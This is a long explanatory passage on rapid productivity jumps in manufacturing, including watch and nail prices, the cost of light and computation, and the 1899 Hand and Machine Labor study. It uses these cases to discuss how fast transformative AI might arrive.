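# Rapid productivity jumps in manufacturing and what they say about the speed of AI progress

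## What counts as a productivity jump

Productivity is the quantity of goods or services that a factory, an industry or an economy produces from a given quantity of inputs, such as work, machinery, energy and materials. In manufacturing it has often grown by one or two per cent a year for generations. At times, however, the cost of a product has fallen to a fraction of its old level within a few years, or an industry's output has multiplied. People who try to forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) study these episodes as precedents for how suddenly a technology can outpace its past progress and how much of an economy changes as a result.

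The same invention can produce a very large jump in one measure of productivity and no visible change in another, so this section starts by defining the terms.

### Cost, output and hours

Output is the quantity of goods or services produced. Unit cost is what it costs to make one item of a given quality. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official American figures for labour productivity. In its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the agency counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked but leaves out paid holidays. It also splits unit cost into a labour part and a non-labour part, and the labour part equals hourly pay divided by labour productivity.

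Labour productivity and unit cost can therefore move by very different amounts. Suppose a chair costs $10 to make, with $6 going on wages and $4 on wood, equipment and other costs. If output per hour doubles and hourly pay stays the same, the wages per chair fall to $3 and the chair costs $7, a drop of 30 per cent. If hourly pay also rises by half, the chair costs $8.50. Similarly, a large gain in one step of a process can produce a much smaller gain overall. If a chair takes five minutes to cut and five to assemble, a saw that cuts ten times as fast reduces the total from ten minutes to five and a half. Assembly has not sped up, so it is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the gain of the whole process.

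The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that output per hour reflects the joint effect of technology, investment, organisation, management and skill. It can therefore rise without anyone working harder or better, so economists also use total factor productivity, which compares output with all measured inputs combined. If capital earns 40 per cent of an industry's income and machinery per hour of work grows by 5 per cent, output per hour should rise by about 2 per cent even if total factor productivity does not change.

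For the distant past, researchers usually have to use prices as a proxy for costs, which works only if sellers' margins stay constant. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016), for example, had to assume a constant mark-up to infer labour productivity in eighteenth-century watchmaking from the fall in watch prices relative to wages (Econlib, 2016). Prices also need quality adjustment, a correction for changes in how good the product is. A watch that sells for the same price but keeps better time has, in effect, become cheaper.

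A productivity jump is a change in unit cost or output per hour that is much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. The definition has no fixed threshold, and it excludes increases in output that come purely from adding workers and plant.

### Transformative AI and the search for precedents

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to name the kind of AI that worried his colleagues. His *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects, a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify.

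Readers tended to underestimate how large a change he meant. Muehlhauser illustrated the scale in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* by charting six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the two world wars, and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Still, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions then in use in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and found them all somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what being "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution would involve.

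Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal have since proposed a numerical threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 per cent a year (a round figure for illustration), the threshold would be 3 to 5 per cent, and productivity would double every 14 to 23 years. This definition is easier to test than Karnofsky's, though probably also easier to meet. "Transformative" still means having an effect on the economy and society comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

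The histories of nails and cotton bear on AI partly through the base rate, meaning how often something happens in a set of comparable cases. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts first asks how often any technology leaps far ahead of its trend, then whether AI has some feature that makes a leap likelier. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.) The group judged the base rate to be very low and the special arguments about AI unconvincing, but treated the question as open. According to its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), if advanced AI arrives in one large leap, it is likelier to come sooner than predicted and to shift power abruptly, and research should then focus more on preparation and warning signs than on extrapolating current trends.

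On one view, how quickly factories can cut costs and multiply their output is part of these forecasts as well as an analogy for them. The working paper *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews models in which machines do essentially all work, and concludes that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not bring it about by itself.

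### Four speeds that people confuse

The best performance anyone has achieved, such as the tallest building or the strongest explosive, can jump while costs stay the same. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons then reached around 4,500 times. Yet Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made a given amount of explosive force any cheaper, though she calls the cost estimates very uncertain. Explosive power per weight matters to someone interested in warfare, but someone interested in production would want to know how fast the cost of one item falls.

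Total output is another measure distinct from productivity. A firm that opens a second identical factory and hires a second workforce has doubled its output without changing its productivity. Productivity can also jump while total output stays close to its earlier trend. AI Impacts estimates, from poor data, that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that strips the seeds from cotton, probably put the amount one person could clean in a day about 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. But American cotton production was already growing extremely fast, and Grace reports that it followed much the same path after the gin as before.

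Productivity across the economy, which averages over everything people make and do, grows slowly. The definitions of transformative AI refer to this growth rate. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.2 per cent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019.

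A very large fall in the cost of one product hardly shows at this level because one product is usually a small part of the economy. Nails made up about 0.4 per cent of the US economy around 1810, according to calculations by the economist Daniel Sichel that Conversable Economist (2022) reports. That was a larger share than household spending on personal computers in 2019. But if the cost of nails had halved overnight, the direct saving would have been 0.2 per cent of the economy, about as much as five weeks of growth at 2.2 per cent a year. A larger gain would have to come from effects on other industries or from many products improving together.

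### From a total change to a yearly rate

Historical sources give changes over all sorts of periods, and comparing them requires a common unit. The usual one is the compound yearly rate:

yearly rate = (end value ÷ start value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Suppose the unit cost of a product falls by 75 per cent over a century, to 0.25 of its starting value. The hundredth root of 0.25 is 0.986, so each year's cost is on average 98.6 per cent of the previous year's, a fall of about 1.4 per cent a year. Dividing 75 by 100 gives only 0.75 per cent a year, which is too low because each yearly cut applies to a cost that earlier cuts have already reduced. At 0.75 per cent a year, the cost would fall by only 53 per cent in a century.

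Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double, and the equivalent for a falling cost is how long it takes to halve. In the example, the cost falls to a quarter in a hundred years, so it halves every 50 years. For slow rates, you can estimate either time by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage change, which here is 1.4 and gives 50 years.

Kelly and Ó Gráda report that the real price of watches fell by 1.3 per cent a year, which they describe as equivalent to 75 per cent over a century. An annual fall of 1.3 per cent compounds to 73 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be rounding.

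The same total change means something quite different when it happens faster:

| Fall in unit cost | Time taken | Yearly fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 years | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 75% | 10 years | 12.9% | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 20.6% | 3 years |
| 75% | 5 years | 24.2% | 2.5 years |

Percentages also make large price falls look more alike than they are. A 75 per cent fall lets a buyer get four items for the old price of one, a 90 per cent fall ten, and a 95 per cent fall twenty. The price after a 95 per cent fall is half the price after a 90 per cent fall.

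Converting doubling times to yearly growth rates can make a famous revolution look small. AI Impacts estimates that the number of books Western Europe produced doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, which means yearly growth rose from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. Annualising growth over a very short period can instead make a small gain look large. The 3.6 per cent in The Tribune's headline is an annualised rate, meaning the gain if productivity grew at that quarter's pace for a full year. Productivity rose about 0.9 per cent within the quarter and stood 2.1 per cent above its level a year earlier.

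### A single step or a new pace

A single step raises performance or cuts cost once, and progress then continues at its old pace or stops. A rate change is a lasting rise or fall in the yearly pace of improvement.

The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, is close to a pure step. It seems to have weighed around five times as much as any earlier ship, it ran at a loss for years, and on many measures no one built a larger one for about forty years. Book production after the printing press looks more like a rate change, as does the brightness of artificial light. Grace estimates that brightness grew by about half a per cent a year before the 1940s and by an average of 90 per cent a year over the following 65 years, mostly through lasers.

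The difference between a one-time drop in cost and a lasting increase in the rate of decline matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose the unit costs of two products both fall by 1 per cent a year. An invention then halves the cost of the first, which afterwards goes back to falling by 1 per cent a year. At the same time, the second product's cost starts falling by 5 per cent a year and continues at that rate. The first product's cost remains lower relative to its starting level for almost 17 years. After 50 years, however, the first costs 30 per cent of what it did at the start, while the second costs 8 per cent.

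In practice the two often happen together, and readers cannot distinguish them on a chart that ends soon after a jump. The American figures above have the same problem to a lesser degree, because growth of 2.2 per cent a year instead of 1.5 will count as a rate change only if it lasts.

The Industrial Revolution counts as a rate change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone single it out because it began self-sustaining growth that has continued ever since, whereas earlier bursts of growth faded. AI forecasters similarly distinguish fast progress from discontinuous progress. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that can produce economic growth of 50 per cent a year to come before AI that can produce 100 per cent, probably by some years. He would call that path continuous even if the gap were short. Growth of 50 per cent a year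 would double an economy in less than two years, so progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

AI Impacts measures each jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. This lets it compare jumps in things as different as bridges and cotton gins.

In the group's own example, a trend has been gaining 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

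The subtraction excludes cases of catching up. If nothing happens for a century and then the whole century's expected progress comes at once, the discontinuity is zero years (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least one hundred. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of a thing, because going from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress even when the thing is trivial, such as the first scooter of a new brand.

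Years ahead of trend measure how surprising an improvement is, not how large it is. Going from 600 to 800 is an improvement of one third, or 5.9 per cent a year over the five years, which would be good but hardly historic in many industries. It scores 95 years only because the earlier trend was so slow. If the trend had been gaining 20 units a year, the same rise would have been ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 5 years, which is too small to count. A product whose cost falls by 30 per cent every year for a decade ends up 97 per cent cheaper with no discontinuity.

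The score also depends on the curve the researcher fits to past data. The illustration assumes a straight line. If the trend had instead grown by a constant third of one per cent a year, the rise to 800 would represent about 86 years of progress and the discontinuity would shrink to 81 years. In real cases, the choice of curve can change the score much more. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, one that accelerates towards infinite size at a definite date, and Grace finds the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. For this reason AI Impacts also judges jumps by eye, and calls them "robust" only if they clearly depart from a well-formed trend.

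## Long price records for watches, nails and lighting

Historians need to know the long-run trend to judge how far an invention ran ahead of it. For most goods made before the twentieth century, the longest records are prices, because merchants, hospitals and courts recorded what things were worth long before anyone counted hours of factory work. Economists have assembled such records for watches, nails, artificial light and computation. Watches and nails became cheaper by one or two per cent a year for generations. Light and computation became cheaper much faster, though the size of the fall depends heavily on what the researcher counts as the product.

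### Adam Smith's watches

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith claimed that a watch movement, the mechanism without its case, might now cost twenty shillings (one pound) and be better than one that cost twenty pounds in the mid-seventeenth century. If Smith was right, the price had fallen by 95 per cent. He attributed such falls to better machinery, greater dexterity and a finer division of labour, and he thought the metal trades offered more room for these than perhaps any other manufacture. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) reprints the passage.

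Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, tested the claim with records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Thieves often took watches, which were valuable and easy to resell, and the owners told the court what they had lost. This gave the two economists values for over 3,200 stolen watches between 1685 and 1810. They converted every value into pounds of 1750 to remove general inflation, then fitted a line to the logarithm of price:

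log(price) = a + b × year

Because the price is in logarithms, b is the proportional change per year. For 1,953 silver watches between 1710 and 1809, b was −0.013, a fall of 1.3 per cent a year, with a standard error of 0.001. The figure was the same for the 281 gold watches. The average price of a silver watch fell from around £6 to around £2. Prices varied a great deal between watches, and the year explains only 28 per cent of the variation in log price, but the fall was similar for cheap and expensive watches.

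A fall of 1.3 per cent a year is well short of Smith's claim, but this estimate assumes that a typical watch of 1800 was no better than one of 1710. Harder metals and more accurately shaped parts probably made watches more durable and precise over that period. Kelly and Ó Gráda had no direct measure of quality, so they supposed that a watch better than three quarters of those sold in the 1710s was equivalent to a middling watch of the 1770s. On that assumption, prices fell by 2 per cent a year, or 87 per cent over a century. Smith's figure would require a watch near the top of the range in the 1710s to match one near the bottom in the 1770s, which they found implausible.

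Smith may have been closer to the truth than this suggests. Kelly and Ó Gráda spread his 95 per cent fall over a century, or 3 per cent a year. But Smith dated the fall from the middle of the previous century, about 125 years before he wrote, and over that period the rate is 2.4 per cent. The first working watch with a balance spring, the part that made portable watches reasonably accurate, dates from 1675. The court records include only 92 watches from before 1710, so they provide little evidence about the decades in which watches may have improved most.

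Court values also have biases. London had no regular police force before 1829, and victims started most prosecutions for theft. In the 1720s the median stolen silver watch was worth £4, more than four weeks' pay for a building labourer, so most thefts would have been worth prosecuting. By the 1790s the median had halved to £2, about two weeks' pay, and some owners of cheap watches probably didn't prosecute. If so, the later records omit some cheap watches, and prices fell more steeply than estimated. Exaggerated losses matter less, since they distort the trend only if exaggeration became more or less common.

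Kelly and Ó Gráda could infer labour productivity from prices because most of the cost of a silver watch was for cutting, filing and assembling its parts. A watch that cost fewer days' wages had presumably taken fewer days to make. Watch prices fell by 1.4 per cent a year relative to wages, almost the same as relative to other prices, because real wages hardly changed. Kelly and Ó Gráda assume a constant mark-up, which they call probably valid in the published version of the paper, quoted by Conversable Economist, because individual producers were small and foreign watches did not enter the market before 1815. The silver in the case makes little difference, as the price without it fell by 1.5 per cent a year.

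Kelly and Ó Gráda cite estimates that labour productivity in British industry as a whole grew by 0.26 or 0.63 per cent a year between 1759 and 1801, depending on the historian. Watchmaking therefore improved two to five times as fast as the average, and did so without steam engines or water wheels. Its gains came from machines that cut gear wheels, a stronger and more uniform steel that the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman developed around 1740, and increasing specialisation. A Coventry watchmaker told Parliament in 1817 that the trade had 102 branches.

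The improvement had stopped by the 1820s, when English watchmakers reached the limits of what small workshops could do with their existing methods. Swiss and later American firms overtook them. The Old Bailey figures do not show this stall reliably, because lesser thefts moved to local courts after 1810, leaving more expensive watches in the sample. People at the time often mentioned imported watches at five shillings, yet the later records contain only 16 of them among more than 4,000 watches. Buyers could still find cheaper watches, but a forecaster in 1810 who projected another century of progress in English watchmaking would soon have been wrong.

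### Two-inch nails

Changes in quality are less of a problem for nails, since a carpenter today would recognise a nail from 1695. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) compiles nail prices from the purchase logs of Greenwich Hospital in London, wholesale markets in Philadelphia and New York, a Pennsylvania manufacturer and US government statistics. Relative to consumer prices, the price of nails fell by a factor of about ten between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. From 1792 to 1930 it fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year.

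Even nails changed somewhat. Until about 1820, smiths hammered many of them by hand from iron rod. Machines that cut nails from thin strips of metal took over in the nineteenth century, and from the 1880s manufacturers increasingly used wire. The old prices are per pound, but wire nails are thinner, so a pound holds about 150 two-inch nails, compared with 85 of the earlier kinds. Sichel therefore converted all the prices to the price of one two-inch nail.

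The choice of unit can reverse a price comparison. *The Price of Nails since 1700* (Sichel 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives prices from the 1897 Sears catalogue, where a 100-pound keg of cut nails cost $1.80 and a keg of wire nails $1.85. Wire nails were slightly more expensive by weight but 42 per cent cheaper by number, at about 12 cents a thousand instead of 21. However, a wire nail has only about half the holding power of a cut nail, so wire nails were about 16 per cent more expensive per unit of holding power. No single comparison is correct for every purpose, because many jobs do not need the extra grip and lighter nails cost less to ship.

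Sichel used a matched-model index because he did not have enough data to estimate what buyers would pay for each characteristic. The index follows one type of nail up to a changeover year and the next type afterwards, with changeovers in 1784, 1814 and 1890. At each changeover he ignored the gap between the two prices, assuming that where both types were on sale, any difference in price reflected a difference in quality.

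The 2017 version reports a fall by a factor of about 15, while the 2021 version reports a factor of 10. Most of the difference comes from the starting date. In 2017 Sichel counted from a peak in the mid-1700s. By about 1800 the price had already dropped by a third, so counting from then lowers the factor from about 15 to 10.

The decline was also uneven. Real prices roughly halved between 1821 and 1860, rose slightly over the next 20 years, and then fell by about three quarters between 1881 and 1930, or 2.9 per cent a year. Since then the measured price of American nails has risen considerably. Imports supplied about 70 per cent of the market by the 1980s, and the remaining American manufacturers moved into more expensive specialist nails. Sichel suspects that this shift explains part of the rise.

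Builders also pay for the labor of driving nails. Using 2020 prices and his own trials with a hammer and a nail gun, Sichel estimated that a nail costs 7.7 cents to buy and hammer in, but 3.6 cents to buy and fire from a gun. Nails for the gun cost about twice as much as ordinary nails, so someone who tracked only nail prices would wrongly conclude that building with a nail gun is more expensive.

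### Light and computation

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, applied the same reasoning to lighting. Candles, gas lamps and light bulbs are too different to compare as objects, but they all produce light, so in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* he priced light itself by the lumen-hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so it takes about 77 hours to produce a thousand lumen-hours. A traditional 60-watt bulb takes about 70 minutes.

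Sichel cites Nordhaus's finding that the real price of light fell by a factor of about 3,400 between 1800 and 1992. That is a fall of 4.1 per cent a year, more than twice the rate for nails. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents Nordhaus's estimates as the time a person had to work to obtain the light. Hours of work fall faster than real prices whenever real wages rise, so the two series measure different things. For eighteenth-century watches, the two measures happened to give almost the same result.

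Much of the gain came from replacing one device with another. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists Nordhaus's figures for the light each device produced per watt. The electric filament bulb of 1883 produced 2.6 lumens per watt, about ten times as much as an early gas lamp. Over the next 107 years filament bulbs improved to 14.2, or 1.6 per cent a year, no faster than the price of nails fell. The compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68.3. These figures measure energy efficiency and leave out the price of the energy and the lamp, but they show why it matters so much how a price record treats new products.

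An index that linked candles to gas lamps and gas lamps to bulbs, as Sichel linked different types of nails, would miss whatever buyers gained at each switch. That risk is tolerable for nails because the types are so similar, but for light the error can be enormous. Conversable Economist quotes Nordhaus as concluding that conventional methods had underestimated growth in the volume of lighting by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the industrial age.

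The price of light may have fallen faster since his series ended. Conversable Economist also describes Haitz's law, a prediction from 2000 that the cost of light from LEDs would fall tenfold every decade, or about 21 per cent a year. The prediction covers only the LED component, and households also pay for the rest of the lamp and the electricity.

Computation is harder to price than light because the work computers do keeps changing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 devices with a person calculating by hand, who might need seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He had to measure early machines mostly by their speed of addition, but he used tests made up of complex tasks for recent ones and joined the measures into one series. Performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion,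 depending on the standard used. The top of that range is 45 times the bottom, which is a larger factor than the entire fall in the price of nails.

Some gaps would remain even with a wider range. Nordhaus had almost no information on how much people used computers for each purpose, and he left out the contribution of software and data networks. He also left out ease of use. He once tried a version of the arithmometer, a calculator from the 1820s, and gave up after an hour without completing a single addition.

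Still, no plausible correction would remove the break Nordhaus found around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the paper, puts the gain over the century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten, or 2.3 per cent a year, which is an ordinary rate for a manufactured product. Progress then accelerated so sharply that the average for the whole period since 1900 was 30 to 35 per cent a year. Extending the old trend from 1940 would have underestimated later progress by many orders of magnitude.

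Converted to the same units, the records look like this:

| Product | Period | Yearly fall in real price | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver watches, no quality adjustment | 1710–1809 | 1.3% | 53 years |
| Silver watches, assumed rise in quality | 1710s–1770s | 2% | 34 years |
| Nails | 1792–1930 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| Nails, fastest period | 1881–1930 | 2.9% | 24 years |
| Light | 1800–1992 | 4.1% | 16 years |
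| Computation | 1900 to about 2000 | 23–26% | about 2.5 years |

### Why prices are an imperfect guide to productivity

Prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with how well a factory works. Sichel separated some of these reasons for nails with a standard piece of accounting:

change in nail price = weighted average of changes in input prices − growth in total factor productivity

The weights are each input's share of total cost. He calculated the productivity term as whatever the inputs left unexplained. His results, in percentage points a year, were as follows (rows may not add up exactly because of rounding):

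| Period | Change in real nail price | Due to materials | Due to wages, services, capital and energy | Due to total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791–1820 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| 1821–1860 | −1.9 | −0.8 | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| 1861–1880 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 1881–1930 | −2.9 | −1.3 | +0.7 | −2.3 |
| 1931–2018 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Between 1791 and 1820, the price of nails barely fell, even as machines replaced hand forging. Productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year, but rising labour and service prices offset most of the gain. Between 1881 and 1930, the price fell faster than nail-makers' own productivity rose because steel was getting cheaper, largely through improvements in another industry.

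These estimates are rough. The cost shares for 1850 come from seven nail-making firms and those for 1870 from four, and any error in the inputs carries over into the productivity estimates. But when Sichel used the 1949 cost shares for all earlier years, the overall pattern hardly changed.

Output per hour rose far more than the price fell. A smith needed about a minute to forge a nail, while a worker today can run seven machines that each make around 500 a minute, which Sichel estimates is a 3,500-fold increase. (In 2017 he assumed fewer and slower machines and got 1,400.) Labour was only about a third of the cost of nails in 1790, so even free labour would have cut the cost by only about a third. The rest of the tenfold fall had to come from lower spending on materials and other inputs. The 3,500-fold figure also excludes the workers who make the wire or build the machines.

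Sellers' margins can shift as well. In 1897 Sears charged almost exactly the producer price for two-inch nails, but by 1960 it charged 70 per cent more than the producer price. Sichel thinks this is probably because Sears had stopped selling 100-pound kegs to builders and sold small packets to households instead, so its catalogue prices increasingly reflected the cost of retailing. Tariffs, taxes and wars also affect prices, which is partly why he reports averages over decades.

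Averaging is probably the most serious problem for anyone looking for sudden jumps. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* explains that its long price series for light weights each source by its share of consumption. Suppose a new lamp supplies light at a tenth of the old price and gains two percentage points of the market every year. A household that switches pays 90 per cent less straight away, but the average price falls by only 1.8 per cent in the first year and takes fifty years to complete the drop. A workshop that halves its costs may also keep its price unchanged, and take the difference as profit, until competitors copy its methods.

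Watch prices could therefore fall steadily even if particular workshops made sudden gains, for example when a spring-maker first obtained Huntsman's steel. The steady fall shows that such gains reached buyers across the trade slowly.

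## Factory records of mechanisation

Records of working time show what a new method did in the workshops and factories that used it, which average prices cannot. In the 1890s the US Department of Labor collected such records for several hundred products, each made once by hand methods and once by machine methods. On average, an operation took about a sixth as much labour time in the machine plants. However, this gap took much of a century to open across American industry, and powered machinery explains only a quarter to a third of it.

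### The Hand and Machine Labor study

In his first annual report in 1886, Carroll D. Wright, the first US Commissioner of Labor, gave examples of how much labour machines could save. In one, a man with hand tools could turn and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three men who divided the work among specialised machines could finish 125 to 150, or 40 to 50 times as many each. In 1894 Congress asked Wright for a fuller investigation, partly because the men who remembered the old methods were dying.

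The work took his staff five years. Their report, *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), fills almost 1,600 pages and covers 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. The product descriptions are very specific, down to the length and taper of a saw file. For each product, the staff listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers and the time each spent. They usually collected two accounts of each method, from places far apart, and published the more complete one.

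Wright wrote in 1900 that a summary of the results would be of the greatest value but that the calculations were impossible. More than a century later, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised the tables and did the calculations. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022) compares the two methods operation by operation.

They could do so because Wright's staff had already matched the hand and machine operations. For example, one plant made a batch of 300 steel garden rakes in 16 operations, with six men. The staff divided the times by 25 to get figures for a dozen rakes, and numbered the operations from 1 to 16. They then listed the steps of the hand method and wrote the number of the equivalent machine operation beside each one. Sometimes one hand operation had become several machine operations, or several had merged into one.

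Atack and his co-authors left out products whose "hand" version already used water or steam power, which reduced the 626 manufactures to 551. They also left out operations that existed under only one of the two methods, since these have nothing to compare with. That left 4,405 matched pairs:

| Hand operations matched to machine operations | Number of pairs | Machine time as a share of hand time |
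|---|---|---|
| One to one | 3,412 | 19.3% |
| One to several | 619 | 14.7% |
| Several to one | 250 | 6.5% |
| Several to several | 124 | 11.2% |
| All pairs | 4,405 | 17.2% |

The overall figure of 17.2 per cent means that labour was about 5.8 times as productive under the machine method. For the merged operations in the third row, it was roughly fifteen times as productive, but the extra gain probably did not come from merging steps. Most of it disappears when operations are compared within a single product, because factories tended to merge steps in products where machine methods did well anyway.

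These averages are geometric means, which give each operation's proportional change equal weight. If one operation falls to half its old time and another to a fiftieth, the geometric mean is a tenth. But if both had taken 100 minutes by hand, together they would now take 52 minutes instead of 200, about a quarter of the old time. The sixfold average for operations therefore does not measure the saving on a finished product. For whole products, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, had already calculated that machine methods needed on average 14 per cent of the hand labour, a sevenfold gain. That average includes the operations without a match.

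### A hundred pairs of shoes

In the entry for men's lace shoes, the staff compared a bespoke shoemaker who made one pair with a factory that made 1,500 pairs, and scaled the figures for both to 100 pairs.

The shoemaker's method had 72 tasks. He traced the customer's feet, cut a pattern and carved lasts, the wooden forms he would build the shoes around. Carving the lasts took 54 minutes and 24 seconds a pair, or about 91 hours for 100 pairs. The factory skipped all of these steps because it bought lasts in standard sizes from specialist suppliers, who turned them on lathes, and used the same lasts for thousands of pairs.

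The factory nevertheless had 173 tasks, more than twice as many as the shoemaker. Some came from splitting up the shoemaker's tasks. The shoemaker chose all the leather for a pair at once, probably so that both uppers came from the same hide, while the factory sorted leather separately for the various parts and later had to match them. In one case the factory combined two tasks, using a heavy sewing machine to attach the outsole and lock the shank at the same time. Other tasks were new, including firing the steam engine and maintaining the machines. Steam drove 80 of the 173 tasks, and workers still did much of the rest with knives and scissors, judging the work by eye.

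The saving on lasts came from reusing them and giving up the individual fit, neither of which a faster carving tool would have achieved. Some of the labour also shifted to last-makers, whose work usually went uncounted, like that of the people who built the sewing machines and dug the coal. The staff sometimes traced an important part that one side made and the other bought, but in general they counted only the labour directly involved in making the product and supervising its production.

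Elsewhere, the machine-made goods seem to have been better. The staff knew that many people considered factory goods inferior, and they took some trouble to find goods of equal quality to compare. Of the 4,405 matched pairs, 63 per cent belong to products for which the staff judged the machine-made version better, and 6 per cent to products for which they preferred the handmade version. Adjusting for quality would probably increase the measured gain on balance.

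### How much came from steam and water

Only 55 per cent of the matched operations used steam or water power at any point. With operations new to the factory included, the share was under half. Wright, however, believed that the operations still done by hand in modern factories were mostly "simple and unimportant".

To estimate what power contributed, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered operations within the same product:

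log(machine time ÷ hand time) = product effect + matching effect + λ × powered

The product effect captures whatever made a factory faster at everything, and the matching effect allows for the four types of pair in the table above. "Powered" equals 1 if the operation used steam or water and 0 otherwise, so λ measures the additional time saving from power. The estimate of λ is −1.037, which means that an operation with power took 65 per cent less time than it would have in the same factory without power.

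That effect is big, but it applied to little more than half the operations. Its average contribution is 1.037 × 0.552 = 0.572 on the logarithmic scale, or 32.5 per cent of the total gap of 1.761. In ordinary numbers, power multiplied average productivity by about 1.8 and everything else multiplied it by about 3.3, which together give the 5.8. If the effects simply multiply, a factory with all the other advantages of the machine plants, but no engine or water wheel, would still have been more than three times as productive as the hand workshops.

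The estimate could be too high, because owners chose where to put the power and would probably have started with the operations where it saved the most time. To correct for this, the three economists took the main verb from each description of hand work, such as "cutting", "sewing" or "overseeing". A member of the team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs, without looking at the 1899 report, by whether any machine in the world could have done such work by 1900. Cutting and sewing qualified, while overseeing and marking did not. The economists then used only the differences in the use of power that this sorting predicted, which removed the part that came from owners' choices about particular operations.

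On this method λ falls to −0.749, and the share that power explains falls to about 24 per cent. The margin of error includes the first estimate. The method assumes that a verb affects working time only through the likelihood that power was used. This seems doubtful for a repetitive task like cutting, which a specialist might learn to do faster even with hand tools. If so, the true share could be lower still.

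In their 2019 analysis, which used only the one-to-one matches, Atack and colleagues found that steam power was associated with a cut of about two thirds in the time a task took, compared with 30 per cent for water power. They attribute the difference to seasonal variation in the flow of water to mills.

### What explains the rest

Much of the remaining gain seems to have come from organisation. The machine plants divided the making of a product into about 60 per cent more operations than the hand workshops did, and each worker performed a much smaller share of them. In the median factory, a worker had one task. This specialisation saved time spent changing tools, let workers do what they were best at, and left newcomers with much less to learn.

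Atack and colleagues put several such differences into a second regression, with 3,876 pairs, and calculated how much of the gap went with each:

| Difference between machine plants and hand workshops | Share of the productivity gap |
|---|---|
| Steam or water power | 34.6% |
| Finer division of labour | 16.3% |
| Age of the hand records | 9.5% |
| Shorter working day | 2.6% |
| Production in large quantities | 2.4% |
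| Products whose handmade version was better | 0.5% |
| Other differences, mostly between types of product | 34.1% |

Except for the finding on power, these are correlations that the three economists could not test further. The division of labour and the use of machines are also hard to separate. A job reduced to one repeated movement is easier to mechanise, and a factory owner who has bought an expensive machine wants somebody working at it all day. Both need a large market, and Atack and his colleagues suspect that canals and railways, by widening the market, did much to make the finer division of labour worthwhile.

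A third of the gap is still unexplained in the last row, so nobody knows in any detail why machine methods helped some products much more than others. Still, these results are hard to attribute to a single invention. An engine was the most important factor that can be identified from the records, but most of the gain depended on other things.

### Why sixfold is not a sudden jump

It is tempting to treat the sixfold gain as something that happened when a factory opened. The records cannot support that, for several reasons.

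The hand records are on average about three decades older than the machine records. Almost all the machine records date from the 1890s, but Wright's staff found a hand workshop from that decade for only a quarter of the products. For the others they relied on old documents, one of them from 1813. Even if the whole sixfold gain had happened within that thirty-year gap, productivity would have grown by 6 per cent a year, which is very fast for a nineteenth-century industry but not sudden.

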